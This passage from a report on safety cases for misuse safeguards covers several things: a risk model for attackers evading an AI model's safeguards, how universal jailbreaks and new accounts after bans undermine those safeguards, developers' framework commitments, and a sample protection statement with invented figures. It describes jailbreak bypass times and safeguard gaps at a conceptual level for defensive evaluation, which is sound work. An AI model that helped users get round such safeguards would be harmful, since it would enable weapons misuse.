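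*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. Experts first write a set of requests that represent the steps towards a particular harm. Testers then try to get answers from the guarded model, and the developer records how much time they spend evading the safeguards to get a given number of requests fulfilled. The developer doesn't ban these testers, so it adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A second group of testers measures that time by trying to get new accounts.

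The next step is to estimate how many people would persist for that long. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards lower R by making the same progress take longer. If an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q useful requests per day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The model's contribution to risk is R with the guarded model minus R with no model.

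In an example with invented numbers, ten people a year attempt an attack that takes 300 requests to an unguarded model, or 60 days of work, and those who finish have a 1% chance of success. If four of the ten would persist for 60 days, the expected number of successes is 0.04 per year. Safeguards add 90 days, and on average only one person in twenty would persist for 150 days, so the expected number falls to 0.005. If the expected number without any model is 0.002, the safeguards cut the model's contribution from 0.038 to 0.003, or by 92%.

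A universal jailbreak would undo most of that reduction. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's experts found one for one system in about seven hours. If an attacker did the same and could then ask all 300 questions freely, E(300) would be about one day instead of 90. Novices would need longer to find a jailbreak, but they could copy an existing one just as quickly. The estimate therefore depends heavily on bans and quick repairs.

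The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing its safeguards after release. If it expects risk to pass the limit, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month. In their example simulation, risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because attacks take time to prepare. A one-month response is therefore fast enough only if the developer notices the jailbreak within two months.

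Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that a published jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. It covers only individuals with little experience and less than $30,000, not states or organised groups. FAR.AI's tests found no jailbreaks for the strongest models, but only at costs below an estimated $14,000, so even these individuals might be able to afford one. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that take few requests, because a one-month response would come too late. The model's main advantage is that critics can dispute each assumption separately, which they cannot do with a statement that the safeguards are strong.

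### What frameworks require over time

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The company's protections as a whole must not get weaker. The policy offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting, and it sets no minimum bypass time or maximum repair time. "Equally robust" is also ambiguous, because it could mean stopping the attacks of 2025 as well as before or holding up equally well against the attackers of 2026, which is much harder.

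For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends a strong case that safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", a standard close to durability. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not promise to. Its first policy was stricter in one respect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

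Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose notable departures from the safeguards it described earlier. Such disclosures can reveal failures, as the August 2026 report did with the contractor gap, but by then the classifiers had been off for eleven months. The company has also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company compared this system with participants in bug bounties it ran from April to September and concluded that the system had at least matched them, which was its goal. If that is right, Anthropic can test its filters far more often.

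OpenAI's requirements are changing. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the 2025 version required misuse safeguards for models with "High" biological or chemical capabilities but had not yet specified what to do at the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching that level. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

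The UK AI Security Institute's guidance, *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, has five steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes those safeguards, collects evidence, assesses it and sets out the full argument. Clymer and colleagues also adopt the guidance's warning that safeguards can become less effective after release, as more people attack them.

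### A model statement of protection

A customer or regulator also needs to know how long a test result remains valid. The statement below expires 90 days after the test. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, the computing part of an attacker's costs nearly halves in that time. If the provider also states the maintenance cost, the statement supports a claim of durable protection under the maintained-filter definition against attackers with the stated access and budget. A claim that losses are bounded would need separate evidence.

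| Item | Entry (all numbers and dates are invented) |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Requests for help with biological weapons in the public chatbot and API, but not in contractor or staff accounts |
| False alarm rate | 0.08% of 200,000 harmless prompts from October's traffic, with labels checked by hand |
| Attacker's access | Sees answers and refusals but not scores, knows the filter's general design, loses the account after 20 blocked attempts and pays $20 for a new one |
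| Attacker's budget | 100 hours of work and $2,000 of computing for each of 40 specialists |
| Bypass time | 4 of the 40 found a universal jailbreak within 100 hours (10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 24%), the fastest in 31 hours |
| Repair time | Median of 3 days and maximum of 11 days from first use to block, for 12 bypasses that testers secretly used on the live system |
| Test date | 2–27 November 2026 |
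| Expiry date | 25 February 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the model or filter, or if a universal jailbreak stays open for more than 11 days |
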